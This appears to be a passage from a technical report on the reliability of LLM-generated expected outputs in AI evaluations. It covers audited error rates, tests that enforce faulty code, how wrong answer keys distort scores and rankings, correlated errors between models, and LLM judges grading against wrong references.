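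### Answers from real records

Sometimes people have already found the right answer in the course of their work. SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, uses real bug reports from GitHub for which the project's engineers accepted a fix. The system under test receives the bug report and the code from before the fix. Its fix can differ from the engineers' if it passes the project's tests, including those that came with the accepted fix.

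Engineers approved these answers for real use, but the tests may require details missing from the bug report, a problem similar to the incomplete statements in AutoCodeBench. Since the fixes are public, they may also be in a model's training data.

A real record can become less trustworthy when the generator edits it. AutoCodeBench also starts from real code, but a model rewrites it, so people's use of the original code is weak evidence about the new version.

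The shop's own order records show which past customers received a refund, and those customers' messages make realistic inputs. However, an employee may have made an exception for a regular customer on day 34, or the limit may have been 14 days at the time. The developer therefore has to decide whether the assistant should make the same decision today.

### Scoring without an expected output

Some tasks have too many good answers for a test case to rely on one expected output. If a system plans delivery routes, for example, thousands of plans may be acceptable. A program can instead check that every parcel is on a van, no van is overloaded, and no driver works more than eight hours. If those conditions cover everything that matters, the check works better than an expected output because it accepts any valid plan. If the developer forgets a condition, such as delivery times, plans that violate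 it will pass.

A developer can also test how replies relate to one another, which software testers call metamorphic testing. If a customer bought the headphones a day later, the refund deadline should move by a day. If the customer words the question differently, the deadline should stay the same. The developer doesn't need to know the correct deadline for either check. A correct assistant will pass both, but so will one that wrongly gives every customer 14 days.

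When the output is an apology or a product description, the conditions it must meet usually go into a rubric for an LLM judge. The developer should check any facts in the rubric and avoid vague conditions. If the rubric requires only a polite and relevant reply, an assistant that apologises politely but gets the deadline wrong will pass.

These designs work well together. For the refund assistant, an employee could confirm the 30-day limit in the policy, a program could compute the deadlines, and a generator could write messages using the dates. A rubric could cover the tone of the replies.

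| Design | Source of the answer | Remaining weakness | Suitable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document with quotes | a passage in the text | the quote may not support the answer, or an exception may be elsewhere | questions about policies, manuals and reports |
| Running a reference solution | the program's output | the program may be wrong or the problem statement incomplete | coding, dates, sums, database queries |
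| Model's solution and tests must agree | the model, with a check for consistency | the same mistake may be in both | coding problems with simple expected values |
| Answer chosen first | a template, a database entry, a planted fact or an existing problem | the question may have other answers or give the answer away | maths, charts, finding information, actions in a test system |
| Real record | what people did or accepted | people make exceptions and mistakes, and models may have seen the record | bug fixes, past customer requests |
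| Conditions only | no stored answer | a wrong reply may meet every condition | planning, writing, checks for consistency |

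## How often are generated expected outputs wrong, and why?

People who checked generated test cases by hand found faults in under 1% to about 20% of them. The lowest rate comes from a dataset that took its answers from existing records and had already been screened to remove the worst items. The highest comes from a model's unedited drafts.

Developers would most like to know the reference error rate, which is the share of test cases whose expected output is wrong or is treated as the only right answer when there are several. None of the audits measured exactly that, so it matters what each one counted.

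### What the audits found

In *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025) built BenchMaker, a program that needs only a short description of what to test. A language model, GPT-4o mini by default, writes multiple-choice questions and works out the answers itself. The researchers checked 80 randomly chosen questions by hand and found that six (7.5%) were faulty. Three had the wrong option marked as correct, and three had no correct option.

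Eighty questions is a small sample. Wilson's formula gives a 95% confidence interval for a share $\hat p$ observed in $n$ cases:

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat p=0.075$, $n=80$ and $z=1.96$, the interval runs from about 3.5% to 15%. At those rates, a dataset of 200 cases would contain between 7 and 31 faulty ones.

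The 7.5% is also what remained after BenchMaker's own checks. The model looks for errors in each part of a question as it writes. It then answers the finished question several times. If its most common answer differs from the stored one, it compares the reasoning behind each and chooses between them. A developer who uses a model's first response does so without these checks.

In *DisastQA* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026), an LLM drafted questions and answers about disasters from passages in real reports, and five researchers in the field corrected the drafts. They found factual errors in 15–20% of drafts, ambiguous wording in 10–15%, and missing facts in 20–25% of the longer, open-ended answers. These are rounded estimates, and they can't be added together because one draft can have several faults. After the corrections, experts answered 1,000 of the multiple-choice questions from scratch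 and agreed with the stored answer on 954. For the other 46, either the expert or the stored answer could be wrong.

At the other extreme, *MISLEADQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) took its answers from official minimum-wage records and other researchers' datasets, and used GPT-6 Astra only to help with the wording. Two models screened every item and flagged 266, and a person removed 64 of those. Two annotators then reviewed every item in a sample of 150, and both accepted 149 of them. The removed items were roughly 6% of the total, not far from BenchMaker's rate, although some may have had faults other than a wrong answer.

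The table adds the human checks of two datasets whose construction is already familiar, AutoCodeBench (by Chou and colleagues) and *YourBench*.

| Audit | Source of the answers | Sample | What counted as a fault | Faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, drafts | an LLM reading a passage | drafts for a 3,000-question dataset | a factual error | 15–20% |
| *YourBench* | LLMs reading part of a document | about 2,000 questions, three ratings each | a question that was unclear, made no sense, or had no answer in the text or quotes | about 15% |
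| Chou and colleagues | running a model-written solution | problems in six programming languages | tests that were wrong or didn't fit the problem statement | 12.4% |
| Yuan and colleagues | the generator's own knowledge | 80 questions | wrong option marked, or no option correct | 7.5% |
| Chen and colleagues, corrected | an LLM's answer, revised by experts | 1,000 questions | an expert chose a different answer | 4.6% |
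| Wang and colleagues | existing records and datasets | 150 questions | at least one of two annotators rejected the item | 0.7% |

### Why the rates can't be averaged

The biggest difference between the studies is when people checked for errors. Chen and colleagues counted errors in drafts, while Wang and colleagues counted the errors that remained after two models and a person had removed bad items. An average of the two figures would not describe any dataset in use.

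The definitions differ just as much. In *YourBench*, 85% of questions passed a check for being clear, sensible and answerable from the source, but the check did not cover whether the stored answer was right. The share of wrong answers could be higher or lower than 15%, because a question could pass with a wrong answer or fail with a right one.

Generators also vary widely around that average. Questions from OpenAI's o3 mini passed 96% of the time on the same kind of documents and under the same criteria. But its questions were among the least varied, because it tended to ask about routine matters. A developer who chooses a generator only for its low error rate may get a dataset of similar, routine questions.

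The AutoCodeBench audit was lenient in some ways. Chou and colleagues told their six annotators to assume that the problem statements were correct, and not to mark a problem down if its tests missed some unusual inputs. The annotators also saw a critique of each problem by DeepSeek-R1, which had already filtered the problems during construction, so its critiques may have led them to overlook faults it had missed. Even so, the share of problems they judged valid ranged from 83.5% for Python to 93.3% for Shell.

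Models available in late 2026 should make fewer mistakes in arithmetic and general knowledge than GPT-4o mini, which came out in 2024 and is far weaker. However, every dataset in the table relies on public knowledge or on text that the generator could read, so the rates give little idea of how often a generator is wrong when it has to guess a company's private rules.

BenchMaker's 7.5% is probably the most relevant starting point for a developer who uses unedited cases that the model wrote from memory, although BenchMaker checks its own work. If the model writes from documents, the draft figures from Chen and colleagues are more relevant. In both situations, checking a few dozen of the developer's own cases gives better evidence than any figure in the table.

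### Mistakes in human-written benchmarks

People get expected outputs wrong too. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, examined a collection of programs that Jin and Chen had released for testing AI code reviewers. The programs solve short problems from three older collections, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. Each program is labelled "correct" or "buggy", and that label is the expected output for the reviewer's verdict.

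The released code for checking the MBPP programs defined assertions to compare each program's result with the right one but never ran them, so a program could return a wrong result and still pass.

Farrag then ran the programs on the strongest public tests and dropped any whose label disagreed with the results. Of the 1,036 programs left, 79 were still wrongly labeled correct, and Farrag later found inputs on which they failed. Farrag searched for such inputs only among programs labeled correct that an AI reviewer had rejected, so there may be more wrong labels.

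Some mistakes were more serious than missing tests. For one MBPP problem, the reference solution in an improved version of the benchmark had the same defect as the program it was meant to check. For two HumanEval problems, the example printed in the task contradicted the benchmark's own expected value, so a system that followed the example would fail.

Farrag also cites earlier research that found that label errors are common in benchmark test sets. The incomplete problem statements in BigCodeBench are a related fault.

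It is harder to say whether people or models make more errors, because few researchers have put questions from both through the same check. Yuan and colleagues had an LLM judge rate how well defined and correct both kinds of question were. With the human-written questions' score set to 1, BenchMaker's questions scored 0.93 against MATH (competition problems), 1.02 against MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects) and 1.03 against HellaSwag (common sense). By this measure the two are about equal, but the judge missed half of the faults that people found in the sample of 80.

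### Where the errors come from

**The generator lacks the needed knowledge or miscalculates.** If a customer buys headphones on 30 January, 30 days later is 1 March, or 29 February in a leap year. A model that treats 30 days as a month could easily store "28 February" as the expected answer.

A model can make such errors even when it has the source text. In one draft from Chen and colleagues' project, the model attributed acid rain to fuel burnt "in factories and cars". The experts changed this to power plants and vehicles, which the passage supported.

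Expected answers seem more likely to be wrong when the questions are harder. When Yuan and colleagues added instructions to make BenchMaker's maths questions more difficult, the judge's correctness score fell from 1.02 to 0.93. Over the same steps, the tested systems' error rate on the hardest questions rose from 52% to 77%. Requests for variety also lowered the correctness score, but by less. Assigning random attributes to each question reduced it from 0.67 to 0.61 in a version without the self-checks. Developers usually want hard and unusual cases, and the answers to those cases most need checking.

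Expected answers can also be wrong when a generator adapts a familiar problem. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (Lan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that models made to answer without any working did far better on benchmark questions they had seen in training than on new ones. For comparison, it used maths problems from the benchmarks GSM8K and MATH, rewritten with different numbers but the same logic. A generator that changes the numbers in a well-known problem can't rely on memory for the new answer either, so it needs to work the answer out, or have a program do it, instead of writing it straight away.

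**The question has several right answers.** The answer to "What is the capital of Georgia?" is Tbilisi for the country and Atlanta for the American state. A generator that writes the question about the country will store "Tbilisi" and may not flag the ambiguity. The question about a landmark on the Seine had the same fault.

Wang and colleagues added the relevant entity, date and place to each question until the source supported only one answer. They also excluded cases where a date range in the misleading text covered the date in the question. The added details make questions longer and less natural, since few customers would write "on 1 January 2015 in California". If a test needs natural questions, the expected output has to allow for more than one answer.

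**The answer depends on private facts.** Suppose a customer asks an online shop, "Do you deliver to the Isle of Man?" Both "yes" and "no" are plausible, so a generator without the shop's delivery policy can only guess. A second model that reviews the case without the policy is also guessing, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that the expected answer is correct.

**An expected answer can be wrong because the fact has changed.** California's minimum wage was $9 an hour on 1 January 2015 and $10 a year later. A model trained on older text may give the outdated figure as the expected answer, and a model with current knowledge can make the same error if it works from an old document.

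Wang and colleagues measured how strongly such documents affect models. They took questions that six fairly small open models could answer correctly with no text in front of them, and added one misleading passage:

| Passages shown to the model | Share of answers that switched to the wrong value |
|---|---|
| A true statement about the wrong year, place or entity | 29.3% |
| A false statement about the right one | 75.4% |
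| The true but inapplicable statement, plus the correct passage | 0.9% |
| The false statement, plus the correct passage | 21.0% |

A shop's folder of documents can easily contain both kinds of passage. An old policy headed "Returns policy 2023" is true but applies to the wrong year. Without the date, the same page reads as a false statement about the present. The experiment suggests that the undated page would do more harm, even if the current policy is also in the folder. In the experiment, models chose the false value 38.1% of the time when it came first and 3.9% of the time when the correct passage came first.

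The six models had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning, so a strong generator would probably do better. But they had already learned the right answers, and a generator won't have learned a shop's returns policy. Dating documents and removing old versions before generation takes little work.

**The expected output requires details that the input didn't ask for.** One of Chen and colleagues' examples asks for a summary of a wildfire's main effects. The reference answer lists 48,000 acres burnt, 15,000 residents evacuated, and hazardous air for three days. A reply that describes large-scale evacuations gets credit for one of the three. This is fair if the system is given the report and the developer wants the figures, but the question doesn't ask for any.

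For the refund assistant, a generator might write the question "Can I return my headphones?" with the expected output "Yes, within 30 days, in the original packaging and with the receipt". A correct reply that gives only the deadline could then fail. Either the question should ask about the conditions, or the expected output should mark which details are essential.

Conversely, if the stored answer leaves out an important condition, the test will pass replies that leave it out too. Chen and colleagues found errors of this kind, in the form of missing facts, in 20–25% of open-ended drafts.

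### Copying what the system does

A generator that has access to the system under test may produce expected outputs that match what the system does instead of what it should do. For example, it may copy a wrong refund limit from the assistant's prompt into the expected answer. Faulty code can cause the same error.

Suppose a programmer changes the code of the shop's website and mistakenly makes it add 14 days to the purchase date instead of 30. The programmer then asks a model to write tests for the new code. The model reads the code and writes a test that expects "17 March" for a purchase on 3 March. The test passes, and nobody notices the mistake. When someone corrects the code months later, the test fails.

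Tests of this sort are called regression tests, and they are meant to detect when a change breaks something that used to work. Older tools such as EvoSuite and Randoop also record a program's current behaviour and assume that it is correct. A language model could in principle do better, because it can often infer what the code is for from names, comments and general knowledge.

*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) reviews several studies suggesting that models often copy what a program actually does into the expected results. Konstantinou and colleagues found this tendency in 2024. In a follow-up, tests generated from faulty code found about 14% of faults, compared with 25% for other tests. Molinelli and colleagues found in 2025 that models struggled to write useful expected results for complex specifications, even when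 the test code was valid.

Haroon and colleagues altered what programs did and had models write tests for the altered versions. Many of the tests still matched the original behaviour. This suggests that a model may go wrong by expecting a program to behave like one it knows, as well as by copying the code.

### The experiment on SciPy, Qiskit and pandas

Charoosaei and colleagues wanted to know how often copying happens in real projects and how long the resulting tests last. They used 145 past code changes from three large Python projects: SciPy for scientific computing, Qiskit for quantum computing, and pandas for data analysis. The experiment had five steps:

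1. The researchers took the code after each change and inserted small faults, for example by swapping a plus for a minus or altering a constant. This produced 60,780 faulty versions.
2. They ran the project's existing tests and kept only the faults that these missed.
3. They checked that each remaining fault was detectable. A model saw the correct and the faulty function side by side, and had eight attempts to write a test that told them apart.
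4. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, received the old code and the faulty new code, but never the correct new code. It wrote a test for the changed lines and had up to six turns to revise it until it passed.
5. The researchers ran each test on both the faulty and the correct version.

The two results put every test into one of four classes:

| Class | On faulty code | On correct code | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
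|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | fails | passes | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | passes | fails | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Weak | passes | passes | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | fails | fails | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Between 8% and 17% of the tests had the faulty behavior as their expected result, while only 2.4–4.8% revealed the fault. In one SciPy example, the inserted fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call to the function caused an error, and the generated test had that error as its expected result.

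In 92 of the 145 code changes, at least one inserted fault led to a fault-enforcing test. The percentages are uncertain because faults within one code change tend to produce similar results. For SciPy, the 95% interval runs from 8.4% to 26.2%. But in all three projects, the interval for fault-enforcing tests lies entirely above the interval for fault-revealing ones.

The researchers also checked whether the model was expecting the program's old behaviour, which the fault might have restored by accident. They ran the fault-enforcing tests on the code from before the change, and the old behaviour explained only 0.2% of the cases they could compare. Tests that expect an error message explained only part of the imbalance. They made up 37% to 57% of the fault-enforcing tests, but without them there were still 2.6 to 4.3 times as many fault-enforcing tests as fault-revealing ones.

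### The rule that decides which tests survive

Part of the result arises because many test-generation tools accept a test only if it passes on the current code. A test that fails is often a bad test, but if the code is faulty, a test with the right expected result also fails, and the tool will revise or discard it.

Under this rule, no accepted test can reveal an existing fault. The table includes fault-revealing tests only because Charoosaei and colleagues kept tests that still failed after six turns. An ordinary tool would have discarded them. Without the failing tests, the share of tests that enforce the fault rises to 21% for SciPy, 11% for Qiskit and 29% for pandas.

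But of the discarded tests that still failed at the end, only 11–14% had found the fault. The rest also failed on the correct code, so a developer who investigated every failure would spend most of the time on bad tests. Charoosaei and colleagues nevertheless recommend that tools report a failing test as a possible fault in the code, and that they take expected results from a specification or a description of the change where one exists.

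Every version in the experiment contained a fault, so these rates apply to code that is wrong in a way the existing tests miss. Most real code changes are probably not like that. If one change in ten had such a fault, only about 1–2% of all generated tests would be fault-enforcing.

The faults were also artificial, and many of those the tests revealed were obvious and unrealistic. A stronger model than Claude Haiku 4.5 might notice more faults, but Charoosaei and colleagues suspect that it might instead be better at following the instruction to make the test pass. They didn't test this. The acceptance rule has the same effect with any model.

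### How long the wrong tests last

The researchers then followed 2,480 pairs, each a fault and a test that enforced it, through later changes to the projects. At each later version, they reinserted the fault and reran the test. By the end, 83–91% of the pairs were still in place. Nearly all the others had dropped out because someone had rewritten the faulty lines. Only seven tests, all in pandas, ever began to detect their fault.

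This persistence results partly from the simulation's design. There was no reviewer who might question a test, and a test that copies a piece of code will keep matching it until the code changes. A more informative measure is how often the projects' own tests later caught the fault, which was for 36% of the pairs in SciPy but only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas.

Having many faults at once made little difference. In 246 simulated histories, the researchers added a new fault and its test wherever they could, up to 24 at a time. The other faults made a test stop accepting its own fault in at most 0.4% of runs. The projects' own tests individually caught between 14% and 30% of the accumulated faults. The researchers meant this as a stress test, and real projects are unlikely to collect faults so steadily.

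### Answers recorded from an AI system

Developers of AI products can make the same mistake without looking at any code. They run the current assistant on 200 questions, save its replies as expected outputs, and compare later versions' replies with them. This is quick, and the saved replies have the right tone and length.

The reference error rate is then the assistant's own error rate. If it gets 20 of the 200 questions wrong, the dataset has 20 wrong expected outputs. The current version scores 100% regardless of its quality, apart from random variation in its replies. A new version that corrects all 20 mistakes scores 90%, and so does one that keeps them and gets 20 other questions wrong.

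The acceptance rule carries over, but the percentages from SciPy, Qiskit and pandas don't, because they depend on inserted faults and on how one model writes tests. Suppose a generator writes 200 cases from the shop's policy and the assistant fails 30 of them. Some of those 30 cases will be faulty, but if the developer deletes them all, or replaces their expected outputs with the assistant's replies, the test set will no longer catch any real mistakes they found. To avoid this, someone has to check each of the 30 against the policy.

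Wrong expected answers probably persist here too. Nobody has a reason to recheck a case that passes, so a wrong answer may stay in the dataset until a better assistant answers correctly and fails the test. By then the developer may trust the stored answer more than the new reply.

Recorded answers are still useful for detecting changes. If the shop switches to a new model, it can compare the new replies with the old ones, and where they differ, an employee can decide which reply is right. Marking these expected outputs as recorded but unconfirmed in a metadata field helps keep them out of any accuracy score.

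## What does a wrong expected output do to a score and to a ranking?

A test case with a wrong expected output fails correct replies and passes replies that make the same mistake. If a worse system tends to repeat the mistakes of the model that wrote the tests, even a few percent of such cases can put it ahead of a better system.

### The arithmetic of a score

Suppose that exact match scores every case in a dataset. Four numbers then determine what a system scores and what it deserves:

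- $e$ is the reference error rate, the share of cases that are faulty
- $a$ is the system's accuracy on the sound cases, where the expected output is right
- $b$ is its true accuracy on the faulty cases
- $m$ is the share of faulty cases on which it gives the same wrong answer as the expected output

$$\text{measured score} = (1-e)\,a + e\,m \qquad\qquad \text{true score} = (1-e)\,a + e\,b$$

The measured score differs from the true score by $e(m-b)$. When the expected output is wrong, the system may give that same wrong output or the correct one. The measured score is too high if the system gives the wrong output more often, and too low if it gives the correct one more often.

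A perfect system has $a=b=1$ and $m=0$, so it scores only $1-e$. A system that always gives the generator's answer has $a=m=1$ and $b=0$, so it scores 100%, although its true score is $1-e$.

The formula also covers cases like the landmark on the Seine, where the expected output is only one of several right answers. A system that gives the expected output in such a case is right, so $m$ can't be larger than $b$, and these cases can only lower a score. They can still change a ranking if one system tends to answer "Eiffel Tower" and another "Louvre".

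### How the worse system wins

Suppose a shop compares two refund assistants on 1,000 test cases. The generator worked partly from an outdated policy page, and 100 of its expected outputs are wrong. System X usually finds the current policy. System Y is nearly as good in general, but it reads the same outdated page as the generator.

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 900 sound cases | 828 ($a=0.92$) | 810 ($a=0.90$) |
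| Truly right on the 100 faulty cases | 70 ($b=0.70$) | 20 ($b=0.20$) |
| Same mistake as the expected output | 10 ($m=0.10$) | 70 ($m=0.70$) |
| Measured score | 83.8% | 88.0% |
| True score | 89.8% | 83.0% |

Y scores 4.2 points higher than X on the test, although X is the better system by 6.8 points. X passes 18 more cases than Y where the expected outputs are right, but 60 fewer where they are wrong.

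If $a$, $b$ and $m$ stay the same, Y still comes out ahead at error rates below 10%, as long as $e$ exceeds about 3.2%. All but one of the audits of generated cases found a fault rate above 3.2%, though not all of the audits counted wrong answers.

X and Y are invented, and their values of $m$ are far apart. For real systems, the damage at least has an upper limit. *SALUS* (2026), which audits tests of systems that turn questions into database queries, points out that correcting one case out of $N$ changes each system's score by at most $1/N$, and the gap between two systems by at most $2/N$. A share $e$ of faulty cases can therefore shift a gap by at most $2e$. With $e=0.10$, correcting the faulty cases cannot reverse a lead of more than 20 percentage points. The gap between good systems is usually much smaller. On the BIRD benchmark, which has 1,534 public development questions, *SALUS*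 could not reliably separate the top system from any of the next 20.

### What happened when people corrected the tests

Several teams have repaired a benchmark and scored the same systems again, and their results show whether errors affect systems unequally. People supplied most of the expected outputs in SWE-bench and BIRD, so the results don't show how large the effect is for generated cases.

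*UTBoost* (2025) added tests to SWE-bench and fixed the program that read the test results. The repair exposed 169 wrong solutions that one version of the benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, had marked correct, and it changed 11 of that version's 45 rankings. In another version, SWE-bench Lite, it changed 18 of 44. Many of these shifts were probably small. Amazon's coding agent had led Verified with 55%, ahead of devlo with 54.2%, and the repair lowered both to 53.6%.

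*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) fixed the annotation errors in a sample of BIRD and reran 16 systems. On average, 16.4 of each system's answers changed from wrong to right and 8.0 from right to wrong. The errors had mostly caused good answers to be marked wrong, but about a third of the changes removed a point that the system hadn't earned. The ranking of the systems also changed considerably.

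The biggest shift came from a faulty scoring program rather than from faulty answers. According to *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026), correcting the program cut the overall pass rate of a group of AI agents from 94.3% to 65.5%, with individual agents losing between 24.0 and 33.6 points. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which had narrowly led with 98.0%, fell behind two Qwen models.

### The argument that errors cancel out

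Developers sometimes defend generated answers by arguing that a ranking needs only relative scores. GPT-5 Mini wrote the 57,750 engineering questions and answers in *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues, 2026), and no experts verified the answers. Three LLM judges compared seven models' replies to more than 5,000 of the questions with these answers and scored each reply from 1 to 5. Naser and colleagues argue that errors in the answers "affect all models equally" and so leave the ranking intact.

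Naser and colleagues also checked the scores for signs of wrong expected outputs. They reason that when an expected output is wrong, a strong model will answer correctly and lose points, while a small model may repeat the mistake. Small models outscored the strong ones on less than 0.1% of the questions. The strong models scored 3 or lower on only 1.7%, which they treat as an upper bound on the risk from wrong answers.

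Faulty cases harm every system's score equally only if $m-b$ is the same for every system. In practice, this would require all the systems to be right equally often on those cases ($b$) and to repeat the generator's mistakes equally often ($m$). People build benchmarks because some systems are right more often than others, so equal values of $b$ would be surprising.

The score patterns reveal a wrong expected output only if the strong models disagree with it, so they are weaker evidence than they look. The table assumes that the judges follow the stored answer.

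| Strong models give | Small models give | Strong models score low? | Small models win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the right answer | the stored wrong answer | yes | yes |
| the right answer | a different wrong answer | yes | no |
| the stored wrong answer | the stored wrong answer | no | no |
| the stored wrong answer | a different wrong answer | no | no |

If the strong models share the generator's mistake, neither check detects it. If the small models then give a different answer, the question even looks like a good one. On 26.7% of the questions, the strong models scored above 4 and the small ones below 3, which Naser and colleagues read as a sign of genuine difficulty. Some of those questions could have wrong expected answers that only the strong models reproduced. The true share of wrong expected answers could therefore be higher than 1.7%. It could also be lower, because strong models sometimes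 fail a sound question.

Naser and colleagues also say that the generator, the tested models and the judges share no training pipeline. However, OpenAI made the generator, the top-ranked model (GPT-5) and one of the three judges (GPT-4.1 Mini). This is a reason to suspect that $m$ is higher for GPT-5 than for its competitors, though the difference may be too small to matter.

Much of the ranking is probably still right. On a scale from 1 to 5, a faulty case can change a system's score on that case by at most four points. If a share $e$ of the cases is faulty, each system's average can therefore shift by at most $4e$, and the gap between two averages by at most $8e$. GPT-5 averaged 4.48 and the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, averaged 2.96, so even in the worst case at least 19% of the expected answers would have to be wrong to close the gap. GPT-5's lead over Claude Sonnet 4, which averaged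 4.31, is less secure, because about 2% could be enough.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Published studies don't usually report $m$, but many report how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. If $r$ is that rate for the generator and the system under test, then

$$m = (1-b)\,r$$

because the system has to be wrong first, and then wrong in the same way. On a yes-or-no question there is only one wrong answer, so $r=1$. If the expected output to "Do you deliver to the Isle of Man?" is wrong, the test passes every wrong reply and fails every right one.

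When questions have more possible answers, models still choose the same wrong one far more often than chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, where random choice would give 33%. For 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, where random choice would give 13%.

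Testing a system with a generator from another company only slightly reduces the risk of shared errors. On the four-option questions, coming from the same company added about 2 percentage points to the rate at which two models shared errors, while a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy added about 5. Accurate models from different companies therefore tend to make the same mistakes.

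Two studies of newer models found similar results. One of them, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model both missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 50% to 71% of the time, depending on the Claude model. The expected rate, given each model's habits, was 27% to 38%. Each percentage is based on only 12 to 15 questions, and for the strongest Claude model the difference could be due to chance.

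*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If that figure is the share of failing models that picked the most popular wrong option, a typical pair of them would agree less often. The shared errors were still common enough to make a majority vote of all 15 models less accurate than the best single model. The vote was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

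In the benchmark, models also resembled others of similar ability rather than others from the same company. This is weaker evidence about errors because the comparison included right answers, and two strong models will agree on most of those anyway.

Wrong answer keys may account for some of the apparent agreement. On one of Ding's questions, all four models chose option D, while the key listed B. The models could share a misconception, or the key could be wrong.

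Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied true-or-false claims and worked out how shared errors depend on accuracy. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

When one model is the generator and the other is the system under test, the share of false claims that both get wrong is the product $em$ from the score formula. Suppose each model is wrong on 10% of false claims. If their errors were unrelated, the system would repeat 10% of the generator's mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.25 between the text answers of 15 open models, and a correlation of that size would raise the figure to about a third.

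They also compared pairs within and across model families, using simple classifiers that read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Errors were less correlated in pairs from different families (0.26) than in pairs from the same family (0.36). But both models in a pair still accepted 8.9% of the false claims when they came from different families, compared with 9.8% when they came from the same one. With another kind of classifier, the mixed pairs did slightly worse than the same-family pairs. Differences in accuracy mattered more than the choice of family.

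None of this would disturb a ranking if every system had the same $m-b$, but a common $r$ doesn't lead to that. Here is what happens to three systems with $r=0.6$ when one case in ten is faulty:

| True accuracy on faulty cases ($b$) | Same mistake as the expected output ($m$) | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 48% | +2.8 points |
| 50% | 30% | −2.0 points |
| 80% | 12% | −6.8 points |

The best system loses the most points because it has the most correct answers that can be marked wrong in faulty cases. The gap between the best and worst systems shrinks by 9.6 points. A higher $r$ for the best system would hardly help it, since it makes few mistakes that could match the generator's. At $r=0.87$, it would still lose 6.3 points.

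Kim and colleagues saw this pattern when they used one model's answers as the answer key for all the others. Models less accurate than the one that supplied the key scored too high, especially if they came from the same company, and more accurate models scored too low.

### The generator as a ceiling

Researchers who evaluate search engines have a related objection to generated answers. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024) argues that a model that writes the answer key becomes "a ceiling on performance". *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) quotes this warning in its list of ways such evaluations go wrong.

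When a language model writes the answer key for a search test, it lists the documents relevant to each query. A search engine gets the highest possible score by ranking all of those documents above any others. If a better engine also finds a relevant document that the model missed, the key counts that document as irrelevant, and the engine scores lower for ranking it among the relevant ones. Soboroff concludes that a new model may therefore appear worse than the old model that wrote the key.

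As Soboroff acknowledges, a system that outdoes the human experts will also score less than 100% on a key written by people. The difference is that the score then compares the system with human performance rather than with another model's.

If a fraction $e$ of the expected outputs is wrong, a perfect system scores only $1-e$. How much this ceiling matters depends on how accurate the tested systems are. Suppose 5% of the expected outputs are wrong. If two systems are truly right on 60% and 75% of the cases, the wrong outputs can't reverse their order, because they can shift the gap by at most ten points. If the systems are truly right on 94% and 97%, the order could easily be wrong. The ceiling is a serious problem when the systems answer the questions about as well as the generator, or better. A team faces this problem when it uses answers generated last year to decide whether to adopt this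 year's model.

This problem disappears when the generator has information that the systems being tested must find for themselves. Soboroff makes this exception for a model trained on human judgments about the same queries used in the test. For the refund assistant, the generator might be given the one paragraph that settles a question, while the assistant has to find it among hundreds of pages. Computing the expected answer with a program gives the same advantage. A fairly weak model can then produce a test for a much stronger one, because the accuracy of the expected output no longer depends on how well the generator could answer the question unaided.

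Scores are least trustworthy when the system being tested contains the model that writes the expected answers. Dietz and colleagues took search systems from a 2024 competition, used Umbrela, an LLM tool that judges relevance, to reorder their results, and then scored the new results with Umbrela's judgments. The reordering improved the results by human standards too, but Umbrela's scores greatly exaggerated their quality. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with Umbrela's judgments, but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human judgments. The two sets of judgments also disagreed about which system was better in 18% of all pairs, more than twice the rate for the original systems.

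### Judges that know better than the expected output

The formula assumes that the evaluator follows the expected output even when it is wrong. An LLM judge might instead disregard it and pass a correct answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested what judges do in this situation.

Lee and colleagues took questions from four public datasets and replaced each correct reference answer with a wrong one. Some replacements were random answers of the same type, such as another person's name, and others were plausible mistakes written by GPT-5. They kept only replacements that conflicted with what the judging model believed. Thirteen models graded two replies to each question, one with the original answer and one with the replacement. The instructions told the judges to grade against the reference, so a verdict counted as correct if it matched the reference.

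Many judges did not follow the reference. GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 98.5% to 49.8% on science questions with random replacements, but GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset.

For a developer with faulty test cases, it matters more which replies the judges passed. The table shows which replies passed when the references were wrong but plausible. Such references resemble a generator's mistakes more closely than random ones do.

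| Judge | Questions | Passed the truly right reply | Passed the wrong reply that matched the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | general knowledge | 3.4% | 71.2% |
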